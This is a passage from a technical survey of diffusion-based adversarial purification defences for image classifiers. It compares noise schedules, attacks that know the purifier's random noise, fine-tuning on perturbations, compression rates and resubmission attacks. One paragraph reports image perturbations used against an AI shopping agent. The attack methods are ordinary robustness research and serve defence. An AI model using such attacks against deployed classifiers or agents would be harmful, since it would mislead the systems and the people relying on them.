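Here t* is the usual level, μ is the mean length for 5,000 clean images, and b and τ are constants. An image of average length gets about half the usual forward noise, and a suspicious one gets up to t* + b. The reverse process is still ordinary DDPM, but a lower starting level means fewer steps and so less reverse noise in total.

SSNI mainly improves accuracy on clean images. On CIFAR-10, it raised DiffPure's standard accuracy from 89.71% to 93.29%. Against a 200-step PGD attack that used 20 draws and included the noise-setting rule, robust accuracy at 8/255 rose from 47.98% to 48.63%, a change about as large as the spread between runs. On ImageNet, robust accuracy rose by 3.3 points.

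Sun and colleagues also compared samplers for DiffPure without SSNI. Accuracy under attack was 47.98% with DDPM and 37.50% with DDIM. This 10.5-point gap is close to the one Lee and Kim found at the same forward level, but both groups attacked through a shortened copy of the purifier, so the same error could affect both results.

*Divide and Conquer* (Pei, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) adds more noise where the classifier's internal activity is strongest. On CIFAR-10, this region gets 200 forward steps and the rest of the image gets 50. The method also changes the reverse noise. While the sampler cleans the noisier region, it keeps replacing the rest with freshly noised copies of the input. It also repeatedly adds several levels of noise and removes them in a single jump, much as the Restart sampler does. The defence kept 59.38% accuracy under PGD at 8/255 and 80.45% under AutoAttack, a gap that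 is consistent with AutoAttack's known weakness against random defences. The tests do not separate the effect of the mask that selects the region from the effect of the extra reverse noise.

*MANI-Pure* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adds more forward noise at frequencies where the input's spectrum is weak. Its reverse process copies low frequencies from the input and adds no extra noise. The method kept 91.02% accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10, but the attack took only ten steps and lowered DiffPure's accuracy by just one point in the same test, so it is too weak to rank stronger defences.

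Bai, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that in speaker verification, forward noise alone gave nearly the same error rates under attack as a full diffusion purifier. In *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification*, they therefore make the reverse process optional and train a network to choose the forward noise for each recording. If forward noise alone worked as well for images, reverse noise would matter little, but image classifiers usually need the noise removed before they can recognise an image.

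An independent test casts doubt on adapting the noise to the input. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, put purifiers in front of an AI agent that picks products on web-shop pages. The attacker could change pixel values by up to 64/255 but did not know about the purifier. Under attack, accuracy was 56.7% with SSNI and 75.0% with a fixed noise level that gave the same accuracy on clean pages. The gap was about as large on a second set of pages. SSNI added too little noise because slowly varying perturbations had hardly changed its estimate. Removing the mask from Pei and colleagues' method made no clear difference. The perturbations were much larger than those SSNI was designed for. SSNI also ran with a deterministic sampler, so its result concerns only forward noise.

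### Controls that are still missing

All of these designs except the corrector either change something else along with the reverse noise or hardly change the noise. DiffAP and Divide and Conquer, for example, also reintroduce the input during the reverse process.

The corrector was not compared at equal standard accuracy, as SSNI was in the web-shop test. A defender willing to lose four points of accuracy on clean images could instead add more forward noise, and Liu and colleagues did not test whether that would match the corrector's gain of 3.8 points. They also left the corrector out of their attacks with known noise, and Zhang and colleagues ran no such attack on random sampling. Testing random sampling this way would be more informative because, according to the Gaussian calculation, it should remove far more of a perturbation than DDPM even when the attacker knows every draw.

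## Revealing the noise to the attacker

Liu and colleagues tested the two accounts of reverse noise by giving the attacker the random numbers that the purifier would use. If reverse noise removes a perturbation, it should still do so when the attacker knows its values. If it only hides which perturbation would work, its protection should vanish. Most of the protection vanished, but some remained.

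### Four levels of knowledge

An ordinary attack on a random purifier looks for one perturbation δ that makes the average loss high:

maximise over allowed δ the average over ε of L(x + δ, ε),

where ε stands for all the noise that the purifier draws. In a known-noise attack, the attacker has the particular ε of the run that will decide the result and maximises L(x + δ, ε) for that run alone. With perfect optimisation, knowing ε can never make the attacker worse off, because the perturbation that suits the average is still available. Some loss of accuracy is therefore to be expected from any random defence. The informative part is how large the loss is and which noise accounts for it.

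Liu and colleagues compared a DDPM purifier with a DDIM one, each with 100 reverse steps. They attacked 1,024 CIFAR-10 images with 20 steps of PGD under the 8/255 limit, using ten noise draws per gradient for the ordinary attack. The classifier on its own got every attacked image wrong.

| Noise values the attacker knows | DDPM (stochastic) | DDIM (deterministic) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.27% | 42.19% |
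| Forward only | 45.41% | 4.98% |
| Reverse only | 38.00% or 35.25% | No reverse noise |
| Forward and reverse | 16.80% | No reverse noise |

The paper gives two figures for an attacker who knows only the reverse noise, 38.00% in a chart and 35.25% in an appendix. The appendix figure is probably correct, because 361 of 1,024 images is 35.25% and no whole number of images gives 38.00%. One sentence in the paper also describes DDPM as having higher standard accuracy and lower robust accuracy than DDIM, but the reported results are the opposite. DDPM's standard accuracy was 85.94%, against 88.38% for DDIM, and its robust accuracy was five points higher.

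A real attacker could be in this position if the purifier's random-number generator started from a seed that the attacker could learn or guess.

### How much depends on secrecy

Liu and colleagues reasoned that if forward noise were the main defence, revealing it to the attacker should reduce both samplers' accuracy by a similar amount. Instead, DDIM lost nearly all its accuracy, while DDPM's fell by only 19 images, a drop small enough to be due to chance. DDPM's accuracy collapsed only when the attacker knew the reverse noise as well. They concluded that diffusion purifiers resist attacks mainly by keeping the attacker from finding the most damaging direction, and that they are weak at removing perturbations.

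DDIM's drop to 4.98% accuracy does not contradict the theorem behind DiffPure, which compares distributions over unrevealed noise. Once the attacker knows the forward noise, only the denoising can protect the classifier, and DDIM's denoising evidently removed little of the perturbation's effect on the classifier.

Against an attacker who knows the forward noise, a purifier with no reverse noise has 4.98% accuracy. Adding reverse noise raises accuracy by 11.8 points, to 16.80%, if the attacker knows that noise too, and by 40.4 points, to 45.41%, if it is secret. As a rough split, secrecy accounts for 28.6 of the 40.4 points.

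Those 11.8 points are to be expected if the extra denoising shrinks the perturbation, an effect that Liu and Wei measured directly with fixed noise. They may also partly reflect a weaker attack, since 20 steps may not be enough to find the best perturbation against DDPM. Either way, "mainly" fairly describes the role of concealment, but "only" would overstate it.

In normal use the forward noise is also secret, and reverse noise then adds only 5.1 points. Either kind of noise alone provides most of the concealment, so the defence fails only if the attacker learns both.

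When the attacker knew the reverse noise but not the forward noise, DDPM did worse than DDIM, which has no reverse noise. This seems to count against removal altogether. The one-dimensional Gaussian example suggests why. The stochastic sampler shrinks the perturbation more than DDIM does, but it shrinks the remaining forward noise by the same factor, so with either sampler the perturbation is the same size relative to the noise that hides it. DDPM's lower standard accuracy may explain some of the remaining gap.

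### Why averaging misses the worst direction

Averaging the loss gradient over more noise draws helps the attacker only up to a point. Part of the gradient is the same for every draw, and the rest varies between draws. Averaging cancels the varying part, which is much of what would make a perturbation effective against a single run.

Suppose, for example, that the changing part is three times as long as the common part, and that the changing parts of different draws are at right angles to each other, as random directions in thousands of dimensions nearly are. Cosine similarity is 0 for two directions at right angles and 1 for two identical directions. The cosine similarity between the attacker's averaged gradient and the gradient of the run that counts would be 0.10 with one draw, 0.23 with ten and 0.30 with a hundred, and it could not exceed 0.32. Following even a perfect average would therefore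 raise the loss only about a third as fast as following the run's own gradient.

Liu and colleagues measured this similarity for DDPM and found values in roughly that range. As they increased the number of draws, the similarity rose and accuracy fell, but both levelled off.

In another test, they eliminated sampling error by restricting the purifier to 128 fixed sets of noise and letting the attacker average the gradient over all of them. Moving along this average raised the loss much less than moving along the gradient for one known set. They took this as evidence that no direction is harmful whatever the noise, and wrote that purifiers with different noise "cannot be attacked simultaneously". That claim is too strong, because each perturbation in this test came from a single gradient and not from a full attack. In the main experiment, the ordinary attack lowered DDPM's accuracy from 85.94%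 to 47.27% under noise that the attacker had not seen, so many images do have perturbations that work for a large share of the draws.

For 128 images, they also plotted the loss over the plane containing the final perturbations from an ordinary attack and a known-noise attack. The loss rose steeply towards the known-noise perturbation and much more gently towards the other. Some of this difference is expected, because the attacker chose the known-noise perturbation for its effect under that same noise. It is more informative to compare the purifier with an adversarially trained classifier, which tends to have a flat loss surface in every direction. The purifier leaves steep directions within the size limit and relies on the attacker not finding them.

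### Training the denoiser on perturbations

If removal is the weak part of the defence, a defender can try to strengthen it. Liu and colleagues developed Adversarial Denoising Diffusion Training (ADDT), which fine-tunes the diffusion model on noise that contains perturbations. Each round of training has three steps:

1. Add noise to a training image, denoise it in a single jump and classify the result. Use the gradient to build a perturbation that makes the classifier err, over five passes.
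2. Rank the perturbation's values from lowest to highest and replace them with values from a Gaussian sample, in the same order. The search in step 1 applies this conversion at every pass too.
3. Mix the converted perturbation with ordinary Gaussian noise, and train the diffusion model to recover the clean image.

The converted perturbation makes up at most 9% of the noise variance. The conversion matters because a diffusion model is designed for Gaussian noise. Fine-tuning on converted perturbations raised the model's FID from 3.2 to 5.2, a modest loss of image quality. When Liu and colleagues trained on unconverted perturbations, FID rose to 13.6.

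| Purifier | Ordinary attack | Ordinary attack, after ADDT | All noise known | All noise known, after ADDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM | 47.27% | 51.46% | 16.80% | 39.16% |
| DDIM | 42.19% | 46.48% | 4.98% | 17.09% |
| DiffPure | 55.96% | 62.11% | 22.76% | 51.63% |
| EDM | 62.50% | 66.41% | 13.33% | 32.94% |

Standard accuracy changed by less than a point for all four purifiers. Extra training on ordinary noise left DDPM's robust accuracy unchanged at 47.27%, so the perturbations were responsible for the gain. ADDT had used one classifier to find them, but the fine-tuned DDPM also improved robust accuracy for four other classifiers by three to four points each. On ImageNet, robust accuracy under a 200-step attack rose only from 35.31% to 35.83%, and Liu and colleagues suggest that larger models and more data are necessary there.

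ADDT raised DDPM's robust accuracy by 22 points when the attacker knew all the noise but by only four under the ordinary attack, presumably because hiding the noise already protected most of the images that better removal of the perturbation would protect. Robust accuracy under the ordinary attack is also a poor guide to how well a model removes perturbations. EDM ranked first of the four under that attack but third once the attacker knew the noise.

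DDPM's lead over DDIM when the attacker knows all the noise grew from 12 points to 22. A better denoiser should produce this kind of increase if reverse noise helps by making the sampler denoise more.

### Secret noise as a key

A known-noise attacker has information that real attackers usually lack. Cryptographers have long had a rule for judging whether a defence deserves credit for protection that depends on attackers lacking such information. Under Kerckhoffs' principle, a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works, as long as a small secret such as a key remains hidden.

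*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) applies this rule to machine learning. A defender may keep a secret if it is easy to replace and an attacker cannot extract it. Randomness drawn afresh for each input qualifies, provided the attacker knows its distribution. On this view, DDPM's legitimate score is 47.27%, and 16.80% is its score when the noise is leaked to the attacker.

Other defences use an actual key. *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (2018) proposes a keyed transformation of the input and calls the key the defender's "information advantage", but warns that an attacker who sees the transformation's output can easily discover the key. In *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020), changing the key means retraining the classifier. Reverse noise has neither drawback, because a 100-step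 DDPM purifier draws about 300,000 new random numbers for each CIFAR-10 image and can then discard them.

Keeping a purifier's noise secret gives less protection than keeping an encryption key secret. An attacker who doesn't know the noise can draw other noise from the same distribution and find a perturbation that often works anyway, whereas a well-encrypted message is useless to someone who lacks the key.

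Athalye and colleagues showed that secret randomness can fail badly as a defence. One defence they examined randomly resized each image and added randomly placed padding. Its designers had reported 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack and dismissed an attack over more of the random choices as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged over those choices and reduced accuracy to zero, even though they counted an attack as successful only if it fooled the classifier ten times out of ten. Accuracy also fell to zero for another defence, whose designers had called the attacker's lack of access to the random values "particularly crucial".

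In all these tests the attacker knew the distribution of the noise but not its values, as the argument for secret randomness requires. The dispute is therefore more about how much protection this secrecy provides than about what an attacker may know. The protection depends on how much the defence's response to the same perturbation varies from one random draw to the next. For random resizing, the responses were so similar that secrecy provided no protection, whereas for diffusion purifiers it provides a good deal.

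*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) concludes that adding randomness rarely helps a defence unless the design uses it in a principled way. One such way is to add enough noise to make clean and attacked inputs hard to tell apart. *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples* (2021) shows that this limits how far the classifier's outputs can shift. DiffPure adds too little noise to benefit, because a full-size perturbation at 8/255 is ten times as long as the noise's standard deviation.

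*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) is the most critical of randomness. It reports that randomness is neither necessary nor sufficient for robustness, that deterministic versions of the defences it studies were just as robust, and that fresh draws help an attacker who can keep resubmitting an input. Diffusion purifiers seem to be an exception to the claim about deterministic versions, since they lost between 30 and 49 points when their noise was fixed and revealed. But a defender could also make a purifier deterministic by averaging its outputs over a great many draws. *Stochastic Security* treats that averaged classifier as the right thing to evaluate for any random defence. Liu and colleagues object that a purifier normally labels an image after a single run, and that a smooth average can hide a steep loss surface in each run.

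### The invariance argument

Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, give a general reason to distrust random preprocessing. They call a classifier F invariant to a random transformation t if F(t(x)) = F(x) for every input x and every draw of t. Their argument has four steps:

1. A random transformation makes an ordinary classifier less accurate, because the transformed inputs no longer resemble its training data.
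2. To recover the accuracy, developers train the classifier on transformed inputs or take a majority vote over many draws. Both make the classifier more invariant.
3. A fully invariant classifier gives the same answer with the transformation as without it, so any attack on the original classifier also works on the defended one.
4. The defence can therefore protect only as far as invariance is incomplete, and incomplete invariance also causes mistakes on clean inputs.

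Gao and colleagues prove the trade-off for a one-dimensional example. Two classes follow Gaussian distributions with means −1 and +1 and standard deviation 1. The attacker can move any point by 1, and the defence adds Gaussian noise with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. They measure robustness as the share of correctly classified points that stay correct under attack. The last column below, which follows from their formulas, gives the usual robust accuracy, which is the share of all points that are classified correctly under attack.

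| Classifier | Standard accuracy | Correct points that stay correct | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 59.4% | 50% |
| Noise added | 71.1% | 70.4% | 50% |
| Noise added, classifier retrained | 76.0% | 65.8% | 50% |
| Retrained, with majority vote | 84.1% | 59.4% | 50% |

The noise increases robustness by Gao and colleagues' measure, and this robustness then falls as the classifier regains its invariance. Robustness by the usual measure does not change. The noise causes errors on clean points and does not prevent any under attack, which is consistent with their view that the apparent robustness comes from errors. However, this example could not have shown a real benefit, because an attacker who can move points by 1 can shift both classes onto the same distribution around zero, where no classifier does better than 50%.

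*On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* shows the trade-off on real images. In its appendix, a CIFAR-10 classifier that was not trained on noise had 14.7% standard accuracy when its inputs carried Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.25, and an attack aiming for a particular wrong label succeeded 1.1% of the time. After training on noisy images, standard accuracy rose to 77.9%, but the attack succeeded 29.5% of the time. Without that training, the classifier resisted the attack but was close to guessing, so this kind of robustness has no value to a defender.

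### A denoiser that restores invariance

A diffusion purifier recovers accuracy by cleaning the image, without retraining the classifier, but Gao and colleagues expect their argument to apply here too. Forward noise reduces invariance, and the reverse process restores it. If the reverse process were perfect, they argue, attacking the whole pipeline would be the same as attacking the classifier alone.

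They could not test this on DiffPure because attacking eight CIFAR-10 images took several hours on their hardware. They warned, however, that DiffPure's original evaluation might have used too few attack steps and noise draws, and later attacks did lower its score.

The argument has a gap when applied to purification. Gao and colleagues define invariance over every input, including attacked ones, but a purifier needs F(t(x)) = F(x) only when x is clean. For an attacked image x + δ, it should break invariance so that the classifier gives the label of x instead of the one it would have given x + δ. Gao and colleagues allow for this when they suggest that future defences give up invariance only on adversarial inputs. Even a reverse process with an exact score wouldn't be fully invariant, because it returns a random image that could have produced the noisy one, and that image may differ from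 the input.

Liu and colleagues' results support this distinction. Even when the attacker knew all the noise, DiffPure kept 22.76% accuracy while the classifier alone kept none, so the purifier still gives some protection. ADDT raised this accuracy to 51.63%, and standard accuracy also rose slightly, from 89.26% to 89.94%. Robustness therefore does not have to fall as a purifier gets better at preserving clean images. Keeping the noise secret accounted for 33 points of DiffPure's robust accuracy before ADDT and about ten afterwards.

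## Holding the noise fixed: how far purification compresses its inputs

Liu and colleagues' known-noise attack showed that a diffusion purifier still gives some protection when the attacker knows its noise. Liu and Wei looked for the source of that protection and found that, under one fixed draw of the noise, purification maps a neighbourhood of similar images onto a much smaller one. This shrinkage is greater with reverse noise than without it, and largely predicts how many attacked images the classifier still gets right.

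### Purified images end up further from the original

DiffPure's designers said their method recovers clean images from attacked ones. Liu and Wei tested this by attacking CIFAR-10 images with PGD at the 8/255 limit, purifying them, and measuring their Euclidean distance to the clean originals. They also measured structural similarity, a standard score of how alike two images look, which is 1 for identical images.

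| Sampler | Distance before | Distance after | Similarity before | Similarity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM | 1.077 | 3.641 | 0.965 | 0.796 |
| Reverse-only | 1.149 | 3.078 | 0.965 | 0.837 |
| DDIM | 1.080 | 2.810 | 0.964 | 0.869 |

Reverse-only sampling skips the forward noise and runs DDPM's reverse process directly on the image, so all its randomness comes from noise added in the reverse process. With every sampler, the purified image was further from the original than the attacked image was, and looked less like the original.

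This effect depends little on the attack itself. When Liu and Wei replaced the attack with random noise under the same limit, DDPM moved the images from a distance of 1.00 to 3.60, almost the same result as with the attack. Purification brought images closer only when the distortion was large. With random noise of up to 32/255 per value, the distance fell from 4.02 to 3.82, and with noise of up to 128/255, it fell from 16.05 to 9.31.

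We would expect this result from sampler theory, since many images could have produced the same noisy input. It is evidence against the claim that purification restores the original, but not against the claim that it removes the perturbation, because an image can change a lot and still lose the attacker's pattern. What matters for classification is whether the clean image and its attacked version end up nearly the same.

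### One image under many draws, many images under one

Liu and Wei separated the effect of the noise from that of the input. When they purified a single clean image many times with fresh noise, the outputs lay about 3.28 from their centre. When they fixed the noise and purified many slightly perturbed copies of the image, purification reduced the copies' distance from their centre from about 1.00 to 0.24. The noise produced about 170 times as much variance in the output as the perturbations did.

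The noise draw also largely determines the direction in which an image moves. One image's movements under different draws had an average correlation of 0.22, while its perturbed copies moved almost in parallel under a single draw, with a correlation of 0.93.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, also concluded that purifiers rarely undo a perturbation. They compared filters, JPEG compression and several diffusion purifiers, including DiffPure. For each image they averaged ten purified outputs as a baseline, then added five random patterns of ±16/255 to the image and averaged ten outputs for each pattern. They put every pixel value into one of three groups:

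- purified, if it stayed within 2/255 of the baseline for all five patterns;
- smooth, if it always moved further than that and in the same direction, although the added noise had pushed it both ways;
- sensitive, in all other cases.

Few values were purified and many were smooth, so purification seemed to turn perturbations into a consistent shift more often than it cancelled them. In a separate check, the diffusion purifiers changed clean images much more strongly than the filters or JPEG did.

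Some of the smooth values for diffusion purifiers may come from the method of measurement. In Liu and Wei's ImageNet tests, purified images differed from the originals by about 12/255 per value. If most of that difference is random, as it is on CIFAR-10, an average of ten outputs still varies by 3/255 or more, which is above the threshold. All five comparisons also use the same baseline, so a random error in the baseline shifts them all in the same direction, and the method records a smooth value. The general finding agrees with Liu and Wei's distances, but the proportions are uncertain.

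### The compression rate

Write f(x) for the purified version of x under one fixed draw of all the noise. For a small perturbation δ,

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + J δ,

where J is the Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which each output value changes with each input value. Liu and Wei call f(x) the anchor point. The noise determines where it lies, and J determines how far from it an attacked image can land. The compression rate for a perturbation is

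‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ / ‖δ‖.

After purification by DDPM with 100 forward steps, an average of 23.1% of a random perturbation's length remained. This average barely changed with the random seed, or when the perturbations were four times smaller or twice as large.

The forward process contributes little, because it only multiplies the perturbation by about 0.95. Nearly all the compression happens in the reverse process. Liu and Wei derived an approximate rate for a single DDPM step:

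[ 1 − βᵢ/√(1 − ᾱᵢ) × m ] / √(1 − βᵢ).

Here m measures how strongly the network's noise estimate for a pixel value responds to that value, averaged over the image. The larger m is, the more of a small change the network subtracts as noise. The injected noise cancels, as it did in one dimension. An offset shrinks where the score arrows converge. Liu and Wei infer that the arrows converge across most of the space of images but probably not everywhere. They do not converge halfway between two clusters, as in the earlier example.

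A purifier can compress perturbations strongly on average but hardly compress them in some directions. The singular values of J are the factors by which it stretches or shrinks its principal directions, and for random perturbations the average squared rate equals the average squared singular value. A rate of 0.231 would result, for example, if the purifier left 164 of the 3,072 directions untouched and erased all the others. An attacker who used only those 164 directions would face no compression. Real singular values are less extreme, but an attacker can similarly exploit the directions along which images vary widely.

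### Accuracy with the noise fixed

Liu and Wei attacked purifiers on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with 40 steps of PGD and exact gradients. DDPM kept 71.9% accuracy when the noise varied and 23.7% when the attack and the test used the same noise. Averaging each gradient over 15 draws lowered accuracy under varying noise to 59.3%. This was their best attack without access to the test noise, so keeping the noise secret raised accuracy by about 36 points.

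In another test, perturbations made for one known noise draw left accuracy at 77.4% when applied to a different draw. This was even higher than under the ordinary attack, probably because ordinary PGD uses new noise at every step and so partly averages over it. The perturbations for two different draws had a cosine similarity of only 0.08. When an attack averaged over 15 draws, its perturbation had a higher similarity, 0.17, to the most damaging perturbation for a given draw.

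To explain why similarity matters, Liu and Wei proposed a simple geometric model. A perturbation fools the classifier if its component along one adversarial direction exceeds a threshold, whatever its other components are. The harmful perturbations of a given length then form a cap on a sphere around the image, and each draw of the noise gives the purifier a different cap. They tested the model on the undefended classifier by turning random perturbations gradually towards the adversarial direction. Accuracy typically fell from 75% to 25% within about a ninth of the turn, which is close to the sudden drop the model predicts.

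With the purifier in place, attacks that pointed closer to the most damaging direction did more harm, again as predicted. But no ordinary attack had a similarity to that direction much above 0.2, so the model is untested between about 0.2 and a perfect match. The attacks also did more damage than artificial perturbations with the same similarity, so the harmful region is not exactly a cap.

All these accuracies are probably too high because the PGD steps were small. Each step could move a pixel value by only a thirtieth of the limit, so 40 steps could move it by at most 1.33 times the limit, while crossing the whole allowed range takes twice the limit. In the distance measurements, the attacks produced perturbations with a length of about 1.08, only slightly longer than random noise and well below the possible 1.74. Liu and colleagues used 20 steps, each a quarter of the limit, and found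 lower accuracy in every comparable test, including 16.80% for DDPM with all the noise known.

On ImageNet, fixing the noise lowered accuracy from 63.7% to 29.5%, but Liu and Wei did not have the computing resources to use exact gradients there. They used BPDA instead, and the changes that diffusion purifiers make to clean images suggest that its identity approximation is poor. Wang and colleagues built attacks on a DDIM purifier and tried them on DiffPure. The attacks made with BPDA succeeded 15.8% of the time, while those made with gradients through the DDIM purifier succeeded 63.6% of the time. An attack with exact gradients would therefore probably lower accuracy well below 29.5%.

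### From compression to robustness

Liu and Wei repeated the fixed-noise attack on CIFAR-10 for three samplers and five settings of the starting level, which is the number of DDPM's 1,000 steps that the reverse process has to cover. For each sampler, the table gives the average compression rate and the robust accuracy with the noise fixed:

| Starting level | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
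| DDPM, compression rate | 0.552 | 0.420 | 0.299 | 0.231 | 0.201 |
| DDPM, robust accuracy | 0.1% | 1.0% | 8.6% | 23.7% | 35.3% |
| Reverse-only, compression rate | 0.461 | 0.355 | 0.248 | 0.195 | 0.177 |
| Reverse-only, robust accuracy | 0.6% | 3.5% | 18.5% | 34.9% | 43.0% |
| DDIM, compression rate | 0.641 | 0.499 | 0.364 | 0.281 | 0.241 |
| DDIM, robust accuracy | 0.1% | 0.4% | 2.2% | 10.9% | 15.6% |

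Robustness depends mostly on the compression rate and only slightly on the sampler. DDPM at level 150 and reverse-only sampling at level 100 have nearly the same rate and nearly the same accuracy. Plotted together, the results lie close to an S-shaped curve that is almost flat at rates above 0.4 and steep around 0.2. Extrapolating the curve to a rate of zero gives close to the standard accuracy.

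Closeness to clean images predicts robustness much less well. For reverse-only sampling, the FID between purified and clean images worsened from 0.150 at level 20 to 0.201 at level 150, while robust accuracy rose from 3.5% to 43.0%. (These FID values come from a smaller set of image features than usual, so they are not comparable with those for image generators.)

The S-shape comes from the classifier. For each image, Liu and Wei searched for the smallest perturbation that would fool the classifier without the purifier. Most of these thresholds follow a bell curve, and the rest are zero because the classifier was already wrong. If purification shrinks every perturbation to 0.231 of its size, an attack at 8/255 reaches the classifier at about 1.8/255, and only images with a higher threshold are still classified correctly. One can therefore predict robustness without attacking the purifier,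 by measuring the compression rate with random noise and counting the purified clean images whose thresholds exceed the shrunken attack.

| Sampler, level 100 | Standard accuracy | Predicted robust accuracy | Measured robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM | 85.5% | 26.0% | 23.7% |
| Reverse-only | 87.2% | 40.9% | 34.9% |
| DDIM | 87.5% | 10.6% | 10.9% |

The predictions rank the samplers correctly and are close for DDPM and DDIM. The six-point error for reverse-only sampling is in the direction expected if the attacker had found perturbations that survive better than random ones. Liu and Wei also name uneven compression and the steepness of the curve near 0.2 as possible causes. A stronger attack would lower the measured figures further, and the method would then overestimate robustness for all three samplers.

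There has not yet been a proper test on ImageNet. Liu and Wei predict 42.2% for DDPM, 38.0% for another stochastic sampler and 0.5% for DPM-20, a fast sampler without reverse noise, but they leave these predictions for others to check. The prediction for DDPM is well above the 29.5% they measured with BPDA, although the two figures come with different standard accuracies, so the settings may not match.

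### What reverse noise adds once the attacker knows it

When the attacker knew every random number, DDPM kept 12.8 points more accuracy than DDIM in these tests, close to the 11.8 points in Liu and colleagues' experiment under the same condition. Concealment therefore cannot explain why the purifier with reverse noise resisted attacks better in either study.

Stronger compression is the natural candidate explanation, and the one-dimensional derivation predicts it, because reverse noise there squares the factor by which an offset shrinks. This rule applies to each direction separately, so squaring DDIM's average rate of 0.281, which gives 0.079, does not predict DDPM's measured average of 0.231. The average mainly reflects the directions in which perturbations survive. If DDIM keeps 82% of an offset along those directions, DDPM should keep 67%, which would lower the average rate from 0.281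 to the measured 0.231. Images are not Gaussian, so this shows only that the measured rates are compatible with the rule.

The gap could also arise because DDPM is harder to attack even when its noise is known. Inaccurate gradients are an unlikely cause, since both studies computed exact gradients and gave the two samplers the same number of reverse steps. Even exact gradients can produce weak attacks if the loss surface is rough, and neither paper reports a known-noise attack with more steps, which would show whether the gap closes. However, Liu and Wei's predictions are evidence against this explanation, because they use no gradients through the purifier and still give a gap of 15.4 points, slightly larger than the one measured under attack.

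Compression may not account for the whole gap. DDIM at level 150 compresses almost as strongly as DDPM at level 100, with rates of 0.241 and 0.231, but its robust accuracy is eight points lower. Because the curve is steep, the small difference in rates explains perhaps three of those points. The rest could come from a drop in standard accuracy at the higher level, from differences in compression across directions that are lost in the average rate, or from a weaker attack on DDPM.

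Reverse-only sampling, which adds no forward noise, kept the most accuracy of the three, 34.9% at level 100. It also had higher standard accuracy than DDPM. Forward noise therefore seems not to help against an attacker who knows the noise, and it may do harm. One possible reason is that the network was trained on noisy images but receives a clean one, so it removes fine detail as if it were noise, along with the perturbation. If so, a noise-free sampler might also do better without forward noise. Liu and Wei did not test that combination, so their results don't show that reverse noise alone caused the 24-point lead of reverse-only sampling over DDIM.

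## Purifying the same input many times: resubmission, voting and guarantees

Suppose that each random purification of an attacked image fails with probability 0.2. If the defender purifies the image once per submission, an attacker who submits it ten times gets at least one wrong label with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. If the defender instead purifies ten copies and returns the most common label, at least six copies have to fail for that label to be wrong, which happens 0.6% of the time.

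| Failure rate of one run | At least 1 failure in 10 | At least 6 failures in 10 | At least 65 failures in 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 40% | under 0.001% | practically 0 |
| 0.2 | 89% | 0.6% | practically 0 |
| 0.4 | 99% | 17% | about 1% |
| 0.6 | over 99.9% | 63% | 99% |

Voting makes misclassification less likely for an image whose failure rate is below one half and more likely for one whose rate is above it. At a failure rate of 0.6, ten votes are slightly worse for the defender than a single run, and 128 votes are much worse. The last two columns assume that the failed runs all give the same wrong label. If they are split between several wrong labels, the correct label can still win the vote.

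### Who gets a second try

*DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) measures the effect of repeated attempts with worst-of-N robustness, which counts an attack as successful if the classifier mislabels any of N purifications of the same image. The paper's example is a login system that blocks a user after about ten attempts, where an attacker needs only one acceptance. Kassis gives filters for spam, phishing and illegal images as further examples. Many of these keep no record of earlier attempts, so an attacker can retry without limit.

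Storing the first label for each image would help little, because an attacker can change one pixel value by one brightness level and have the image purified again with new noise. Single-run accuracy is the right measure only when the attacker has one attempt or when each attempt is costly.

### How failures are spread across images

The arithmetic applies to each image separately, and an average over images doesn't show how failures are distributed among them. A robust accuracy of 43% could mean that every attacked image fails 57% of the time, in which case almost none would be classified correctly in all ten of ten submissions. It could also mean that 43% of images never fail and the rest always do, in which case the attacker would gain nothing by resubmitting.

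DiffPure lies between these extremes. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Wang and colleagues measured 42.54% accuracy averaged over ten purifications per image, and 22.66% worst-of-ten robustness, which counts an image as correct only if all ten purifications succeed. Across the three purifiers they tested, between a third and nearly half of the images failed on some purifications but not others.

Some of this loss occurs even without an attack. On unperturbed images, DiffPure's accuracy averaged 90.98%, but only 76.56% of images got the right label in all ten runs. A worst-of-ten score should therefore be compared with about 77%, not 91%.

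The paper also proves that an unbiased estimate of robustness against M submissions needs at least M test runs per image. With fewer runs, the standard estimate is too high on average. For example, an image with a failure rate of 0.2 per run passes a single test 80% of the time but survives ten submissions only 11% of the time.

Resubmission also changes which perturbation an attacker should look for. A perturbation that works on only 30% of draws has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. The attacker can concentrate on draws that share a weakness and ignore the others. The attack in *DiffHammer* does this by giving more weight to gradients from draws that a common perturbation seems likely to fool. It reduced DiffPure's worst-of-ten robustness to the 22.66% above, compared with 31.05% under PGD with ordinary gradient averaging.

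Purification can add this risk to a classifier that did not have it. Without a purifier, an adversarially trained classifier always gives the same answer for the same image, so resubmitting the image does not help an attacker. One such classifier kept 60.0% accuracy under attack on its own. With DiffPure added, its average accuracy under attack fell to 51.75% and its worst-of-ten robustness to about 35%.

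### Faulty gradients in earlier attacks

*DiffBreak*, which appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2025 and in a revised version in February 2026, combines the stricter count with a review of attack code. Kassis argues that all earlier programs for computing exact gradients through a purifier had faults that made the defences look stronger. These programs save memory by recomputing parts of the run. The main faults were:

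- **Mismatched times.** A rounding difference made the recomputation call the diffusion network at slightly different times from the original run. At DiffPure's usual setting, the resulting error was as long as the correct gradient.
- **Missing guidance.** The programs left out gradients that run through a purifier's guidance.
- **Mixed step sizes.** The code for *DiffHammer* applied gradients meant for large denoising steps to images computed with small ones.
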